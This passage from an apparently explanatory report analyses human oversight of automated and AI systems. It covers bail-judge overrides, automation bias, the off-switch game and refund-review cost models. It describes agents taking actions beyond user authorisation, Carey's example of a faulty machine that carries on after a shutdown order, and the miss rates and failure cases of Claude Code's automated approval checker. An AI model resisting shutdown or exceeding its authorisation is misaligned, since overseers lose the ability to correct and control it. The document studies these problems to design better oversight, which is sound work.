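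These limits assume that the reviewer's error rates stay the same however common the system's errors are. But a reviewer who rarely finds anything wrong may read less carefully, which makes reviewing less worthwhile when errors are rare.

### Judges who override an algorithm

The calculation also assumes that the reviewer can tell right outputs from wrong ones reasonably well. Some of the best evidence on whether people can do this comes from judges who set bail. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States where an algorithm recommended whether to release or detain each defendant before trial. The algorithm used a points score based on factors such as age and earlier convictions. Judges could override it for any reason, and did so in about 12% of the cases where it recommended release and in more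 than half of those where it recommended detention.

The law required these judges to release most defendants while keeping misconduct (missed court dates and new arrests) low. Comparing their results with the algorithm's is hard because nobody can observe how a detained defendant would have behaved if released. The court assigned about 60 judges to cases almost at random, so strict and lenient judges dealt with similar defendants. Angelova and colleagues could therefore use the defendants released by lenient judges to estimate how those detained by stricter judges would have behaved.

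They then compared the misconduct rate among the defendants each judge released with the rate the algorithm would have achieved by releasing the same share. Keeping the share equal separates a judge's skill at predicting misconduct from her preference for how many people to detain. A judge who detains more people because she considers a new crime especially harmful isn't necessarily worse at estimating who will commit one.

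At the same release rates, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points on average, or 15%. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of all judges would have done better by overriding the algorithm at random.

The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, and for similar-looking defendants. They seem to have made better use of information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, substance abuse and finances, while the less skilled judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The less skilled judges also overreacted to dramatic events. After hearing a case in which a released defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence, they detained more of the low-risk defendants in other cases, with no detectable reduction in misconduct.

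The judges may have been pursuing goals the study didn't measure. Angelova and colleagues found similar results when they counted only missed court dates, only new crimes or only violent crimes, and when they separated defendants by race or age. This makes that explanation less likely but doesn't rule out every other goal. The data also end in March 2020, and a judge with a points score is in a different position from someone supervising a modern AI agent. The wide variation between judges is probably the finding that applies best to other settings, and it means that an organisation that knows only its overseers' average performance can't tell whose overrides to trust.

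Angelova and colleagues also cite research from medicine and hiring. Abaluck and others (2021) found that measurable differences in how patients respond to treatment didn't justify most departures from treatment guidelines for atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) found that managers who often overrode a hiring test made worse hires. But Finkelstein and others (2022) found that doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less often than other patients do, perhaps because they know more. Departing from a rule can reflect expertise, so a high override rate doesn't by itself show that an overseer is doing harm.

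### Do people and AI do better together?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together. The paper reports the differences in standard deviations, using Hedges' g.

| Comparison | Difference (g) |
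|---|---|
| Person with AI, compared with the person alone | +0.64 |
| Person with AI, compared with whichever was better alone | −0.23 |
| The same, where the person was better alone | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI was better alone | −0.54 |

On average, AI helped people, but a person and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. The last two rows matter most for oversight. They show that adding a person improved the results when the person was better at the task than the AI and made them worse when the AI was better.

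One of the experiments shows this well because it used the same set-up for several tasks, with an AI that was right 73% of the time in both of these:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

People would have scored 73% on the hotel reviews by accepting every AI answer, so their changes must have introduced about 4 more errors per 100 answers than they corrected. In the bird task, people's changes corrected about 17 more errors per 100 answers than they introduced. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI, but they didn't test this directly.

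This is a problem for human oversight because organisations often adopt AI where it outperforms people. Sterz and colleagues report the same criticism, that the people whose imperfections the system was meant to overcome end up supervising it. AI systems have also improved a lot since 2023, so they probably now perform better alone on more tasks.

However, accuracy is a poor measure of oversight if some errors do more harm than others. Letting every flagged refund through is the right decision in 80% of cases and costs $40 per case, while blocking them all is right in only 20% but costs $24 per case. A reviewer can make a system less accurate and still reduce harm if the errors they catch are serious and the ones they add are minor. Most of the experiments measured how well people did a task, not how often they prevented a disaster.

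In more than 95% of the systems, people made the final decision after seeing the AI's answer. Giving them explanations or confidence scores made no significant difference on average. Dividing the work better between people and the AI might help more. For refunds, the agent could check the dates and amounts while the reviewer judges whether a customer's unusual story is plausible. Only three of the experiments tried splitting the work in advance, too few to show whether it works.

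### When people follow the system too readily

The opposite mistake is to accept an output that the overseer should have challenged. Automation bias is the tendency to use a system's answer instead of looking for information and thinking it through. Overseers with this bias miss interventions because they see the output but don't examine it.

Bail decisions show that a recommendation can strongly influence people. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright used a natural experiment in which judges received an algorithm's recommendations in some cases but not in others. In borderline cases, a recommendation to be lenient increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40%. McKay (2025) explains in *Who decides?* that the recommendations changed judges' decisions even when the algorithm's risk predictions stayed the same. The judges were therefore responding to the advice itself,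 not only to the information behind it.

The judges in the study by Angelova and colleagues often overrode the algorithm, but they also followed its recommendations. When its advice switched from release to detention, the share of defendants they released dropped by almost 14 percentage points. So people can defer too much in some cases and too little in others, and asking them to "trust the AI less" may fix the first mistake while making the second more common.

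Deferring to a system improves decisions when its advice is good, so neither the 30% to 40% nor the 14 points measures automation bias. To measure it, we have to know which outputs are wrong and compare how often people get those cases right with and without seeing the system's answer.

The refund organisation could run a small trial of this kind by planting 200 wrong payments over several months and hiding the agent's decision and reasoning in a randomly chosen half of them. Suppose the reviewer catches 80 of the 100 errors when the agent's answer is hidden but only 60 when it is visible, a drop of 20 percentage points. If one in five flagged cases is a wrong payment and each missed one loses $200, showing the answer costs an average of $8 per flagged case. The organisation could then repeat the trial with the reviewer noting a first impression before the agent's answer appears, to see whether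 that helps.

### Why would a machine let a person stop it?

So far, the system has had no influence on whether the person intervenes. A capable AI agent might be able to bypass its overseer, and Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, examine when it would have a reason not to. In their model, a machine tries to do what is best for a person but is unsure what the person wants. The game has three steps:

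1. The machine considers an action that is worth U to the person. U may be negative, and the machine doesn't know it exactly.
2. The machine acts at once, switches itself off or proposes the action and waits. Switching off is worth 0.
3. If the machine waits, the person either allows the action or switches the machine off.

A rational person who knows U, the action's value, allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative, so a machine that waits for the person's decision keeps the good outcomes and avoids the bad ones. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the action is worth +10 and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. Waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, so the machine gains an average of 4 by letting the person decide.

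The machine gains from waiting for the person's decision only if it is uncertain whether the action is good, because the decision then gives it new information.

People make mistakes, though. Suppose the person allows some bad actions and stops some good ones, at the same error rate:

| Chance that the action is good | Person's error rate | Value of acting | Value of waiting | Gain from waiting |
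|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0% | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 60% | 20% | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 60% | 40% | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 95% | 0% | 9 | 9.5 | 0.5 |
| 95% | 20% | 9 | 7.5 | −1.5 |

In this example, waiting is better than acting only if the person would be wrong less often than the machine. The paper uses a more realistic model, in which people err mostly when little is at stake, but finds the same trade-off between the machine's uncertainty and the person's mistakes. It gives the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, where it would be irresponsible to show the toddler an off switch.

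Making the machine extremely uncertain isn't a good solution, because it would defer so much that it would be too inefficient to be useful (*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game*, 2017). If the refund agent referred all 2,000 of its daily decisions to a reviewer who can handle 150, most would get no review.

The main objection is that the result depends on the machine having a correct model of what people might want. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example in which a programming error reverses a sign in the machine's model in 10% of cases. In half of those, the machine takes an action that reduces the person's utility by 50. The machine is uncertain about the person's preferences, but it rates the action highly under every possibility its faulty model allows. An order to shut down therefore gives it no reason to stop, and it carries on. This is a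 serious weakness, because people most need an off switch when the machine's design is faulty.

Carey shows that the person does better if the machine has a hard-coded rule to obey the shutdown order, whatever the machine estimates. Even this rule fails if the machine can avoid the situation in which the rule applies. He concludes that the theory can't replace a working shutdown button.

The person may also lack information that the machine has. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant that is about to run code to delete some files. Only the user knows which version of the operating system the computer has, and only the assistant knows which version the code was written for. The wrong combination either does nothing useful or crashes the computer. If the assistant always waits for permission, the expected value is 1. If it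 runs the older, less dangerous type of code without asking and waits for permission only with the newer type, the expected value rises to 1.75.

A machine designed to benefit a rational person can still have a reason to bypass them. If the assistant could tell the user everything it knew about the code, the user would always make the right choice and the value would be 2. But Garber and colleagues also show that allowing limited communication can make the best strategy less deferential, so giving the user slightly more information doesn't necessarily make the machine more likely to wait.

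Developers don't generally build today's AI agents to maximise an explicit estimate of their user's preferences. The game is therefore best read as an argument about how to design machines, not as a prediction of whether a particular agent will let a person stop it.

### Is it safer to do nothing when unsure?

Overseers may feel that they should leave a system alone unless they are confident it is wrong. The threshold doesn't support this as a general rule. Suppose the reviewer can't tell whether a $200 payment has a 5% or a 25% chance of being wrong:

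| Choice | Expected cost at 5% | Expected cost at 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Let it through | $10.00 | $50.00 |
| Block it | $28.50 | $22.50 |
| Review it, including $3 of labour | $6.43 | $14.13 |

If the true figure is 5%, letting the payment through costs less than blocking it, but if it is 25%, letting it through costs much more. Reviewing the payment costs the least in both cases. Uncertainty is therefore a reason to find out more if there is time.

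The case for intervening early is strongest when the harm would be irreversible. Suppose an agent may be about to destroy records worth $1 million that nobody can restore, and needlessly pausing and restarting it would cost $30. Pausing is then worthwhile if the chance of losing the records is above about 0.003%, or 1 in 33,000, so even a faint suspicion justifies it.

Stopping an AI system can also cause irreversible harm. A patient may die because someone switched off an insulin pump, or because a hospital suspended a tool that would have moved an urgent scan to the top of the list. If stopping wrongly and failing to stop when necessary would each cause one death, D equals L and the threshold is 50%. The overseer should then do whatever is more likely to be right, because the principle of avoiding irreversible harm doesn't favour either choice. "When in doubt, switch it off" is therefore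 a dangerous rule for a system that keeps somebody alive, even though it works well for an agent that tidies files.

Looking for an action that keeps both options open is more useful than choosing immediately between intervening and leaving the system alone. Suppose a courier's delivery record will arrive within the hour and show whether a refund is valid. Holding the refund until then costs $6, compared with an average of $24 for blocking it and $40 for letting it through. Holding is no longer the best choice if the record is unlikely to arrive or the customer urgently needs the money.

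Whether doing nothing is cautious also depends on what happens by default. In the refund queue, the money goes out if no one intervenes. If flagged payments were held by default, doing nothing would keep the money from the customer.

### Blame for acting and for not acting

People tend to judge a harmful action more severely than an equally harmful failure to act. Psychologists call this omission bias. In vaccination experiments, some people reject a vaccine that would cause fewer deaths than the disease it prevents, because they would feel responsible for deaths from the vaccine.

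A reviewer who gives extra weight to the harm from their own wrong blocks lets too many errors through. Suppose a wrong block costs $30, but the reviewer counts it as $60. They will then block a $200 payment only if the chance that it is wrong is above 23%, instead of 13%. They will let through a payment with a 20% chance of being wrong, which costs $40 on average, although blocking it would cost $24 on average.

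One reason to treat actions and omissions differently is that many people believe causing harm is morally worse than allowing it. This argument is weaker for an overseer than for a bystander, because the organisation has given the overseer the job of preventing harm, just as a lifeguard has the job of preventing drownings. Another reason is that an unusual action may have side effects the overseer can't foresee, whereas the system's normal operation is at least familiar. Those side effects belong in the estimate of D, so they don't justify counting D twice.

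Blame can also push people to act. A released defendant who commits a crime may appear in the news, while nobody can prove that a detained defendant would have behaved well. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards. Misconduct rates changed little, so public scrutiny didn't make the judges' decisions noticeably better.

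The refund reviewer gets the opposite feedback, because customers complain about blocked refunds but rarely report money they receive by mistake. If the organisation relies on complaints, the reviewer will learn to block less, even if that costs more overall. The organisation can correct this by checking a random sample of both blocked and approved payments. If samples representing a week's work contain 10 wrong blocks and 5 missed errors, the blocks have cost $300 and the missed errors $1,000, even though the reviewer has probably heard only about the blocks.

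## How can the factors be combined, and what if intervention is not feasible?

At 14 flagged cases an hour, the refund reviewer makes most decisions after the money has gone, and even good judgement can't make up for that delay. Other shortfalls can be offset. For example, an organisation may accept higher labour costs to avoid errors. It therefore makes sense to assess interventions in two stages, first ruling out those that can't work and then comparing the costs of the rest.

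### Four conditions that cannot be traded off

An intervention has to meet four conditions before its cost matters:

- A working intervention exists, and the overseer can reach it.
- It fits the problem.
- Somebody on duty may use it.
- The time margin is positive.

The expected benefit of an intervention is the chance that it works multiplied by the harm it would prevent. An intervention that doesn't exist, doesn't fit the situation or comes too late has no chance of working, so its expected benefit is zero even if it is free. The burdens of labour and delay add together, so an organisation can accept more of one to get less of the other.

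The conditions on existence, fit and permission follow the preconditions of Gaube and colleagues, who count time sensitivity as one characteristic among several. A low cost could then seem to make up for a late intervention, so a separate condition on time prevents this.

Permission differs from the other conditions because a person without it may still be physically able to act. But if overseers could weigh permission against other factors, they could break any rule by judging the harm large enough. It is better to change an obstructive rule in advance.

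The time margin also varies from case to case. A refund review that starts at once usually finishes in time, but one that starts after a long wait in the queue is useless. When the possible harm is modest, a plan passes this stage if the intervention can arrive in time under realistic conditions, and the organisation counts the share of late cases in the cost comparison. If one late intervention could kill somebody, the organisation should set a minimum success rate at this stage and reject any plan below it.

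### Should a person or a machine respond?

The cost comparison builds on research into automation. Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, proposed a way to decide whether a person or an automated system should have the job of detecting failures. They based it on expected values, much as signal detection theory does when it analyses how observers tell real signals from noise. The analysis needs these inputs:

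- the probability of a failure (p)
- how often the person and the automation each miss a real failure (m)
- how often each of them raises a false alarm (f)
- the costs and benefits of wrong and right decisions, which don't depend on who decides

If we count a right decision as costing nothing, a missed failure as costing L and a false alarm as costing D, then for either candidate:

Expected loss per case = p × m × L + (1 − p) × f × D

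The candidate with the lower expected loss should do the job. If the person misses fewer failures but raises more false alarms, the person is the better choice when

p × L × (m of automation − m of person) > (1 − p) × D × (f of person − f of automation)

The left side is the harm the person prevents by missing fewer failures, and the right side is the harm from the person's extra false alarms.

Suppose the organisation could replace the refund reviewer with software that misses 35% of wrong payments and blocks 1% of valid ones. One in five flagged payments is wrong, a missed error costs $200 and a wrong block costs $30. The software's expected loss per case is therefore 0.2 × 0.35 × $200 + 0.8 × 0.01 × $30 = $14.24, compared with $9.20 for the reviewer. But the reviewer needs wages and takes longer, so we have to add the costs of labour and delay before choosing.

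The comparison can also show that a person adds nothing. *Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019) analyses an alert in a milk-processing plant that tells an operator a container is empty and ready for cleaning. The operator can start the cleaning or go and look. When the alert sounds and the operator agrees with it, going to look has an expected cost of 749.98 Israeli shekels, compared with 0.14 for starting the cleaning. The alert is so reliable that the operator should follow it even when they suspect it is false. By the paper's measure, the operator's responsibility for the outcome is zero. The operator may be able to intervene, but the plant shouldn't count this as a safeguard.

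One weakness of such comparisons is that people's error rates change when their job changes. In *Human Factors in Automation Design*, Lee and Seppelt criticise assigning each task to the person or the machine, whichever does it better, as if the tasks were independent. The operator can end up with an incoherent collection of tasks that were too hard to automate. If software took over the easy refunds, for example, the reviewer would see only the difficult ones. The old figures of 4 minutes per case and 20% misses would no longer apply, and the organisation would have to measure them again.

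The best responder can also change within seconds. In *Adaptive Automation*, Inagaki (2003) describes his analysis of an engine failure during an aircraft's take-off run. The pilot should abort the take-off below a critical speed, but above it should continue and then make an emergency landing. The pilot has only 1 or 2 seconds to recognise the alert, understand the situation, decide and start to act. Inagaki's model allows for false alerts, for pilots who misunderstand or hesitate, and for the consequences of wrong or late decisions.

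He found that the pilot should decide if the aircraft is far below the critical speed, and the computer should decide if the aircraft has almost reached it and the pilot may hesitate. In between, the better choice depends on the situation. A clearer display that shows "Go" or "Abort" instead of "Engine failure" would help the pilot, but in experiments, switching authority between pilot and computer led to more accurate decisions than better displays alone.

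### Completing the refund case

The refund review meets all four conditions when the problem is a single wrong payment. The reviewer can block the payment, blocking it fixes the problem, the rules allow the reviewer to do so, and a prompt review finishes in time. The organisation can therefore compare the cost of reviewing with the cost of having no reviewer.

If payments go out by default after 30 minutes, about 22% of decisions come too late at 12 cases an hour and about 61% at 14. A late decision has the same result as no review, which costs $40 on average. Every review also costs $3 in labour:

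- At 12 an hour: 0.777 × $9.20 + 0.223 × $40 + $3 = $19.07
- At 14 an hour: 0.3935 × $9.20 + 0.6065 × $40 + $3 = $30.88

If the organisation instead holds each payment until the reviewer has decided, no decision comes too late, but every hold of more than 30 minutes costs $6:

- At 12 an hour: $9.20 + 0.223 × $6 + $3 = $13.54
- At 14 an hour: $9.20 + 0.6065 × $6 + $3 = $15.84

| Option | Cost per flagged case at 12 an hour | At 14 an hour |
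|---|---|---|
| Pay everything | $40.00 | $40.00 |
| Block everything | $24.00 | $24.00 |
| Review, with payment as the default | $19.07 | $30.88 |
| Hold until reviewed | $13.54 | $15.84 |

If payments go through by default, adding two cases an hour changes whether it is better to review cases or block everything. The change happens at about 13 cases an hour.

Holding payments is the cheapest of these options at both volumes. At 14 cases an hour, changing the default saves about $15 a case. Replacing the reviewer with one who never makes a mistake would save only $3.62 if the default stayed the same, because most decisions would still be late.

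The software from the earlier example costs $14.24 a case. That is more than the cost of holding payments when the workload is 12 an hour, but less when it is 14 an hour. So the choice between a person and software depends on the workload in this example.

### How far can we trust these figures?

The calculation for payment as the default assumes that the reviewer takes cases in order, including payments that are already final and can no longer be blocked. If the reviewer skips those, about 83% of decisions arrive in time at 14 cases an hour. The cost falls to about $17 a case, so reviewing is cheaper than blocking everything at both volumes, although holding payments is still slightly cheaper. The reviewer can skip final payments only if the queue shows which ones they are.

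The figure for holding payments depends on a busy reviewer being as careful as a relaxed one. Suppose overload raises the share of wrong payments that the reviewer misses from 20% to 60%. Mistakes then cost $25.20 a case instead of $9.20, and holding payments at 14 an hour costs $31.84 a case in total. Blocking everything, at $24, is once again cheaper, as it is whenever the miss rate is above about 40%. To find out whether the reviewer's miss rate is that high, the organisation should plant test cases in the busiest hours, since results from a quiet morning could be misleading.

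Blocking everything would also refuse four valid claims for every wrong one. The $30 covers only the organisation's cost from a wrong block, not the refund owed to the customer. If customers have a legal right to their refunds, the organisation may not be allowed to block everything. Holding payments would then be the cheapest option in the table again, even with an overloaded reviewer.

But $31.84 is twice the cost of holding payments when the reviewer is attentive. If hiring a second reviewer at $45 an hour lightened the workload enough to bring the miss rate back to 20%, the total would fall to about $16 a case, including both reviewers' idle time.

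### Unknown probabilities, shared causes and rights

Organisations rarely know the probabilities, but they often don't need exact ones. At 14 cases an hour and with an attentive reviewer, holding payments is the cheapest option if between about 5% and 32% of flagged payments are wrong. A small random sample may be enough to show that the share is within this range.

If the plausible range is wider, the organisation can use a criterion other than expected value. Sheridan and Parasuraman also discuss such alternatives. A common one is to choose the option whose worst plausible result is least bad. If anywhere from 5% to 50% of flagged payments may be wrong, paying everything could cost up to $100 a case, blocking everything up to $28.50 and holding payments up to $27.39, so the organisation should hold them. With a new agent, people may not even be able to give a plausible range, but they can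 still limit the possible loss by restricting what the agent can do.

Errors that share a cause are a more serious problem for the calculation. Suppose a courier's tracking system fails and 100 of the 200 refunds that the agent decides in an hour are wrong, which puts $20,000 at risk. The reviewer can check about 15 cases in that hour, so even if every case checked was wrong and the reviewer corrected them all, this would save only $3,000. Holding all 200 payments for more than 30 minutes would cost $1,200 and could save the full $20,000. An average over ordinary days would not reveal this. The organisation should assess an outage as a separate problem, with its own intervention and time margin.

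A second check is also less valuable than it seems when both checks fail for the same reasons. If a reviewer misses 20% of errors and software misses 35%, both will miss the same 7% only if their mistakes are independent. In Anthropic's study of 1,053 testers, 110 dangerous commands got past both the testers and the automated check, compared with about 100 if their mistakes had been independent. The difference was small there, but a reviewer and a program that both use the same faulty courier data could miss nearly all the same errors.

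Some harms can't sensibly be given a price. A hiring tool that marks down non-native speakers may cost the employer very little, so a calculation based on the employer's losses could favour leaving the tool alone. Putting a high price on discrimination isn't a good solution, because a large enough saving could still outweigh it. The organisation should instead set a limit on such harm and exclude every option that breaches it before comparing costs. Legal duties such as those in Article 14 of the AI Act work the same way, since an organisation can't escape them by showing that oversight is expensive.

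Claude Code has a technical version of such a limit. Anthropic designed the automated check in Claude Code's automatic mode never to approve certain actions, such as sending a user's code or secrets to an outside destination. Users who want to do this have to leave that mode or run the command themselves.

Some hard choices remain even with limits. Every hiring process carries some risk of discrimination, so somebody still has to decide how much risk is acceptable. Reporting the number of people affected next to the cost in dollars at least makes that decision visible.

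### What to do when a person can't intervene effectively

If human intervention fails one of the conditions or costs too much, the organisation can change the system or the work around it.

| Measure | Factor that it changes | Refund example |
|---|---|---|
| Change the default | Risk of not acting | Flagged payments wait for a decision |
| Flag fewer cases | Frequency | Low-risk payments go out without review |
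| Review plans instead of single actions | Frequency and effort | The reviewer checks the agent's plan for a batch of late parcels |
| Limit permissions | Harm from an error | The agent can pay out no more than $20 by itself |
| Slow the system | Frequency or time available | The agent decides 150 refunds an hour instead of 200 |
| Automate the stop | Time required | Software holds payments when courier data fails |
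| Do not deploy | The need to intervene at all | Staff decide refunds by hand |

**Changing the default.** Lee and Seppelt distinguish management by consent, in which automation acts only if the operator agrees, from management by exception, in which it acts by itself. Moving the refund agent from exception to consent means a late review delays a payment but doesn't let a wrong one through. But reviewers can't handle any more cases than before, so if more than 15 arrive each hour, the backlog grows all day and a flat $6 no longer covers the cost of the delay. Management by consent is also unsuitable where waiting is dangerous, as with an insulin pump.

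**Flagging fewer cases** works best if the automatic check can identify the safer ones. Suppose 5 of the 14 payments it flags each hour have only a 5% chance of being wrong. Letting those 5 through costs the organisation $50 an hour in errors, but the reviewer can then decide about 95% of the other 9 in time. If payment is the default and the reviewer works strictly in order, the total cost falls from about $432 to $209 an hour.

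People also exempt cases from review to reduce their own workload. By June 2026, almost half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let shell commands run without an approval prompt. According to Anthropic, many of these rules allowed practically any command.

People can make fewer decisions by reviewing a plan or a finished product instead of each action. Claude Code users reject plans far more often than single actions, which suggests that they give plans more attention. At the robotics company Nuro, research agents run overnight and engineers review the finished code changes in the morning. The engineers can still reject the code, but their review comes too late to prevent any harmful action that an agent took during the night.

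**Limiting permissions.** If the refund agent can pay out at most $20 by itself, letting a flagged payment through costs at most 0.2 × $20 = $4 on average. A review would cost $5 even without delay, so the organisation could stop reviewing these payments. Staff would have to handle larger refunds.

Permissions can also depend on whether people can inspect and reverse an action. In its automatic mode, Claude Code can read files and edit those in the user's project without a further check, since developers can review the edits through version control, which records changes. Shell commands and changes outside the project get closer scrutiny.

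Slowing the agent from 200 refund decisions an hour to 150 would reduce flagged cases from 14 an hour to about 10.5. The share of late decisions would fall from 61% to 11%, but customers would wait longer for the agent. Adding a pause before each payment takes effect would allow more time to intervene without reducing the number of cases.

When a person may not be able to intervene in time, the intervention can be automated. Inagaki describes a system for combat aircraft that warns the pilot to pull up when a collision with the ground is imminent. The computer takes control and pulls up only if the pilot doesn't react strongly enough. This requires a manoeuvre that is nearly always right in the situation. Pulling over was the wrong manoeuvre for the Cruise robotaxi, which dragged a pedestrian as it did so.

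**Not deploying the system.** Without the refund agent, staff would have to decide all 2,000 refunds in a ten-hour day by hand, which would cost $6,000 at 4 minutes each. With the agent, holding and reviewing 120 flagged payments costs about $1,600, and the 16 unflagged wrong payments cost another $3,200 if they average $200 each. The agent is cheaper by roughly $1,200 a day, before counting its running costs and the mistakes that staff would make. If it made twice as many unflagged errors, deciding refunds by hand would probably be cheaper, however well the reviewer did.

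Gaube and colleagues leave open what organisations and regulators should do when meaningful oversight isn't achievable. An organisation should not deploy the system if no combination of the other measures meets its limits, or if the remaining losses exceed the system's benefits. It may be able to deploy the system for a narrower task first.

### Automated approval in practice

Claude Code's auto mode, which checks actions in place of the user, combines several of these measures. A fast filter that leans towards blocking first checks each action. If the filter flags an action, a slower step reasons about it and makes the final decision. The check receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to get an action approved.

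Anthropic tested the check on 10,000 actions from its employees' normal use and on 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user authorised:

| | Harmless actions blocked | Unauthorised actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both steps | 0.4% | 17% |

The slower step makes the tool much less annoying but lets more dangerous actions through. By Sheridan and Parasuraman's method, if one action in 1,000 is dangerous, using both steps does less harm than using the fast filter alone as long as a missed dangerous action is less than about 780 times as harmful as a needless block. A needless block usually leads only to a retry, so the fast filter alone might be the better choice for an agent that could delete a company's production database.

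The 17% comes from only 52 actions, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The sample also leaves out any dangerous actions that nobody noticed, because Anthropic collected it from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it afterwards.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check recognised that the action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the change's history. Users may be able to prevent some of these errors by saying exactly what the agent is allowed to change.

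After the check blocks 3 actions in a row or 20 in a session, the agent stops and returns control to the user. If needless blocks were independent, a session would need about 5,000 harmless actions to reach 20 of them by chance. The cause is therefore probably a real conflict or a repeated error in the check, and the user should find out which before approving anything. If the agent is running without a user to ask, the program ends instead.

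As of August 2026, Anthropic still advised users to review changes to high-stakes infrastructure carefully themselves rather than rely on auto mode. A rough calculation supports this. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous and auto mode's check misses 17% of those, about one in 5,900 approved actions is dangerous. If a person paid $45 an hour spends a minute on each approved action and catches 80% of the dangerous ones, the review pays for itself when a missed action would cost more than about $5,500. A mistake could plausibly cost that much on a production database, but not on a scratch file. If the person catches only 13.6%, as the testers in Anthropic's study did, the threshold rises to about $32,000.

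Data from real use also favour auto mode, though less clearly than Anthropic suggests. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, a model judged that 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so differences between users or tasks may explain part of the gap.

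### Do automated checks only move the problem?

If people can't watch an agent closely enough, they may not be able to watch the software that checks it either. Inagaki notes that a computer with the authority to decide when automation takes over can fail because of faulty hardware, software or data. Operators may therefore have to monitor it constantly on top of their original work.

The failure of a reliable automated aid can also be hard to notice. Lee and Seppelt describe how the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* lost its satellite positioning signal and started estimating its position from speed and heading. The electronic chart continued to show the ship on course. For more than 24 hours the crew trusted the chart and missed signs that it was wrong, including lights on the shore and changes in the colour of the water, until the ship ran aground.

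People can oversee a check differently from how they oversee the agent. At the systemic layer, they can examine a sample of the check's decisions, plant test cases and correct recurring mistakes. Reviewing 200 decisions a week at 2 minutes each takes less than seven hours, even if the check makes millions of decisions. The reviewers also have days rather than seconds to think about a case. The *Royal Majesty*'s crew could have applied this principle by regularly comparing the position on the chart with one from an independent source.

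A two-week pilot by Anthropic and the AI safety company Apollo Research gives some support to this reply, although Anthropic arranged and reported the pilot itself. Apollo tested the check with artificial attacks and suggested improvements. Anthropic made changes, and Apollo tested the check again, including on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The miss rate across all the attacks fell from 12% to 7%. On the unseen attacks, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, but it missed about 2% of those the old version had caught.

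Evidence from outside the developers is mixed. The weakness that METR and Redwood Research found in OpenAI's monitoring supports the objection, because the monitoring itself needed oversight. It also supports the reply, because people at the systemic layer found the weakness. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, AI took over much of the reviewing without a rise in reversed code changes, which is weak evidence for automated checks. Neither case shows how quickly people would notice that a check had started to fail.

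The reply is convincing when errors recur and each one does limited damage. If an automated refund check starts to miss a new type of error, a weekly sample may reveal it after a few thousand dollars in losses, and the organisation can then fix it. The reply is much weaker when a single missed action could be catastrophic, because a correction at the systemic layer helps only with later cases. An agent shouldn't have permission to delete a hospital's only copy of its patient records, however low the measured error rate of its automated check.
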